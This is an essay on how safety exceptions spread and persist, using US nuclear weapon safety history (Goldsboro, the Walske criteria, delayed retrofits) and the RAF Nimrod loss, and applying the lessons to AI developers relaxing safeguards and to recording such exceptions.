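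In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman tried to work out how many deaths the Army had assumed. If natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, a rate of 1 in 100,000 implies that the largest bomb would kill 50 million, which he finds ridiculously high. But the Special Weapons Project wrote that the wartime rates were the ones that matched natural disasters, which lowers the implied toll to 5 million. That is at least imaginable for a very large bomb in a big city.

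The Special Weapons Project proposed applying the wartime rates to weapons in "operational storage", even when the country was at peace. This category included bombs on aircraft waiting to strike and weapons flying over friendly territory. The project argued that the country had to accept some risk to keep its ability to retaliate. It assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be in this category at any time, but warned that new ways of operating could raise that share. Although the report was only a proposal, it shows how easily a wartime standard can be extended to military readiness in peacetime.

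### Weapons that always work and never go off by mistake

Early atomic bombs were fairly safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which held both together and were ready for immediate use. According to documents described in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted part of the bomber force armed and ready at all times, and in 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental detonation "approaches zero".

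Carl Carlson, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, which designed the weapons' electrical systems, was less sure. In 1959 he wrote that keeping weapons ready made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He also saw that an accident could help the enemy, because the public might force the military to cut its nuclear forces, or commanders might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was thus a reason for more safety as well as more readiness.

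Sometimes a better design reduced the conflict. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a January 1958 safety review of a new missile warhead. The reviewers found that anyone who understood its circuits could set it off with a little equipment and time, and proposed relying on guards. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, instead added a switch that would complete the arming circuit only when it sensed the forces of a real flight. When an Army officer objected that the switch might interfere with the warhead as it re-entered the atmosphere, the engineers turned it round so that it responded to the launch instead. The Air Force accepted the device, but the Army never agreed that it was necessary.

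### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out pins that normally kept the bombs from arming. One bomb's parachute opened, and it went through its usual arming steps on the way down. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute and missed some of the steps. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

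Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Switches of the same kind had failed in other incidents.

The military already knew about one of the weaknesses. Cords ran from the aircraft to the pins so that the crew could pull the pins out, and the break-up pulled the cords. The military had begun removing the cords, but had not reached these bombs. Bombers kept flying on alert with nuclear weapons for seven more years, until after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

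### The stricter figures of 1968

Before 1968, a typical requirement was that faulty components should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally setting off a warhead. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the weapons laboratories, noticed that nobody had specified what this chance applied to. If it was one in a million for each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which he thought no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each accident involving a weapon.

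Walske issued new criteria on 14 March 1968:

- In normal storage and use before launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions before launch, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million for each accident or exposure.
- After launch but before the final arming signal, it must not exceed 1 in 10,000.

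For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the first criterion gives a total chance of 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or about one in a million a year if each weapon served for ten years. The risk from accidents depends on how many occur. *Command and Control*, in the London Review of Books, cites an estimate of 1,200 significant incidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. If each had carried a one-in-a-million chance, the total would have been about 1 in 800.

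Stevens dates the discussions behind the new criteria to 1967, after a nuclear-armed B-52 crashed in Spain in 1966 but before the crash of another in Greenland. In his account, Walske worried about the old requirement's ambiguity and the political trouble it could cause. The Soviet threat had not eased, so officials could evidently adopt a stricter rule while the rivalry continued.

However, Walske wrote the criteria for future weapons, so they did not make the bombs already on alert any safer. He also told the laboratories that he did not expect the criteria to slow development or make it more expensive.

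### How long known faults stayed in service

By the end of 1973, Peurifoy had concluded that many of the older bombs might be unsafe in a fire or crash. He wanted to retrofit them, but when his team briefed Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, some were indifferent and others were opposed. The opponents said a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that newer weapons would replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

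In November 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler put the warning in writing to the Atomic Energy Commission. He recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more over the next decade. Until then, he advised restricting their use on alert to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". This would have been a narrow exception, with a stated test and a plan to end it. Stevens says the response was mostly to delay by requesting further studies.

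Those studies could not establish how unsafe the weapons were. No weapon had gone off by accident, so officials reasoned that they could keep studying the problem and improve the stockpile gradually. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. When Sandia reviewed its safety history in 1987, more than 12 years after Fowler's letter, four types of weapon it had singled out as urgent were still a concern.

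The absence of a detonation in 1,200 incidents was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb used for years without a catastrophe, it shows only that the chance of a detonation was probably below about 1 in 400 per incident. Walske's criterion for accidents was 1 in a million, which is 2,500 times stricter.

In another case, officials acted under outside pressure. The National Security Archive (2022) describes how senior officials evaded questions about the W69, a warhead for a missile that B-52s carried on alert. In 1989 and 1990, a senator took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* published the story. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

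### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire near Kandahar, Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct next to one of the tanks.

The RAF first fitted Nimrods for air-to-air refuelling in 1982, as an urgent measure for the Falklands War, which lasted ten weeks. The RAF made the equipment permanent in about 1989, and Haddon-Cave identified that modification as one of the design changes that had created the danger.

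MOD had a chance to find the fault between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod from BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to MOD. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave found that people at all three organisations had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years.

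He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the MOD, including a target to reduce logistics costs by 20%, which had distracted people from airworthiness. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan kept the old aircraft busy on long flights that depended on air-to-air refuelling, while their replacement was years late. He thought this Nimrod would probably have left service before the accident without that delay. In his account, the safety case had missed the fire hazard, so nobody had weighed it against the mission's needs and chosen to accept it.

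In 2008 a coroner urged MOD to ground the Nimrod fleet until its risks were ALARP. Ministers kept it flying, though MOD had already stopped refuelling the aircraft in the air and using the hot-air system in flight. The Nimrod MR2, the model that had crashed, left service in 2010. That year MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator and introduced its system of named duty holders. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming the aircraft was safe.

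### What kept exceptions narrow and what let them spread

The Nimrod and the American bombs both stayed in service partly because officials expected to replace them soon and treated the absence of past disasters as evidence of safety. Both reasons can last indefinitely, because replacements can be delayed repeatedly and officials can mistake luck for good engineering until a disaster happens.

An exception also spreads when its wording describes a condition that can last, such as readiness. Bombers could be on alert every day for decades, whereas imminent combat is rarer and easier to recognise. Cheney's ban set a clearer limit, since crews could tell whether the country was at peace. The refuelling equipment had no such limit. After the Falklands War it was part of the aircraft, and MOD would have had to make a new decision to remove it.

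Dissent helped when officials had to make a decision about it. Richard Shay, a reviewer from the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Navy had not done enough to stop a crew member from tampering with the launch circuits of Polaris missiles. Walske agreed, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars. Peurifoy and Fowler had equally serious evidence about the bombs, but the officials who received it could order another study instead of deciding.

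Secrecy made this easier. According to the *London Review of Books*, the Pentagon withheld a 245-page list of nuclear accidents from some of the government's safety experts. Specialists cannot easily challenge a claim that a weapon is safe if they do not know about its past accidents.

These cases do not show that every exception spreads. Investigators would have had little to write about an exception that ended on time and hurt nobody, so the famous cases overrepresent failures. Supporters of exceptions can also point out that the United States kept its deterrent through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion, although at Goldsboro that record depended on one switch.

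### From one state's weapons to companies' software

The historical cases cannot show how quickly exceptions spread between competing companies, and that spread may be the greater danger with AI. One government owned the American bombs and could order changes to all of them, and no one copied the Nimrod's safety case to keep up with a competitor. AI developers have separate owners, and an exception for one company can give another a reason to ask for the same.

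In 2022, Ord warned against using the atomic bomb as a guide to AI, partly because new technologies such as AI were not weapons and the world was not on the brink of total war. Governments have since begun to treat AI as a military race, which makes the comparison closer. But unlike the bomber crews, companies have a commercial reason to prolong an exception, because they earn money every day a model stays on sale.

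Software is easier to repair than a bomb. A developer can restore a safeguard within hours unless it has published its model's weights, so it has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place for 12 years. But an exception could carry over from one model to the next without anyone deciding to renew it, much as the refuelling equipment remained after the war ended.

Outsiders would need a record of each AI exception, starting with the request, to judge whether exceptions stay limited. The record should say which safeguard the developer wanted to relax, for which model, what it believed about its rivals, who approved the request and when the exception would end. Later entries should show whether the belief was true, whether the developer restored the safeguard on time, and whether the exception came to cover other models. The record should also include refused requests, because an authority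 that approves every request is not limiting exceptions. MOD's exemption certificates already require several of these details.

The public record for AI is still thin. In the best-documented example, Anthropic widened its policy's exception for extreme emergencies and dropped the promise behind it in less than two and a half years. One company's history cannot show how often exceptions outgrow their limits in general. Even if an authority granted 20 exceptions and all of them ended on time, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an overrun rate above about 14%.
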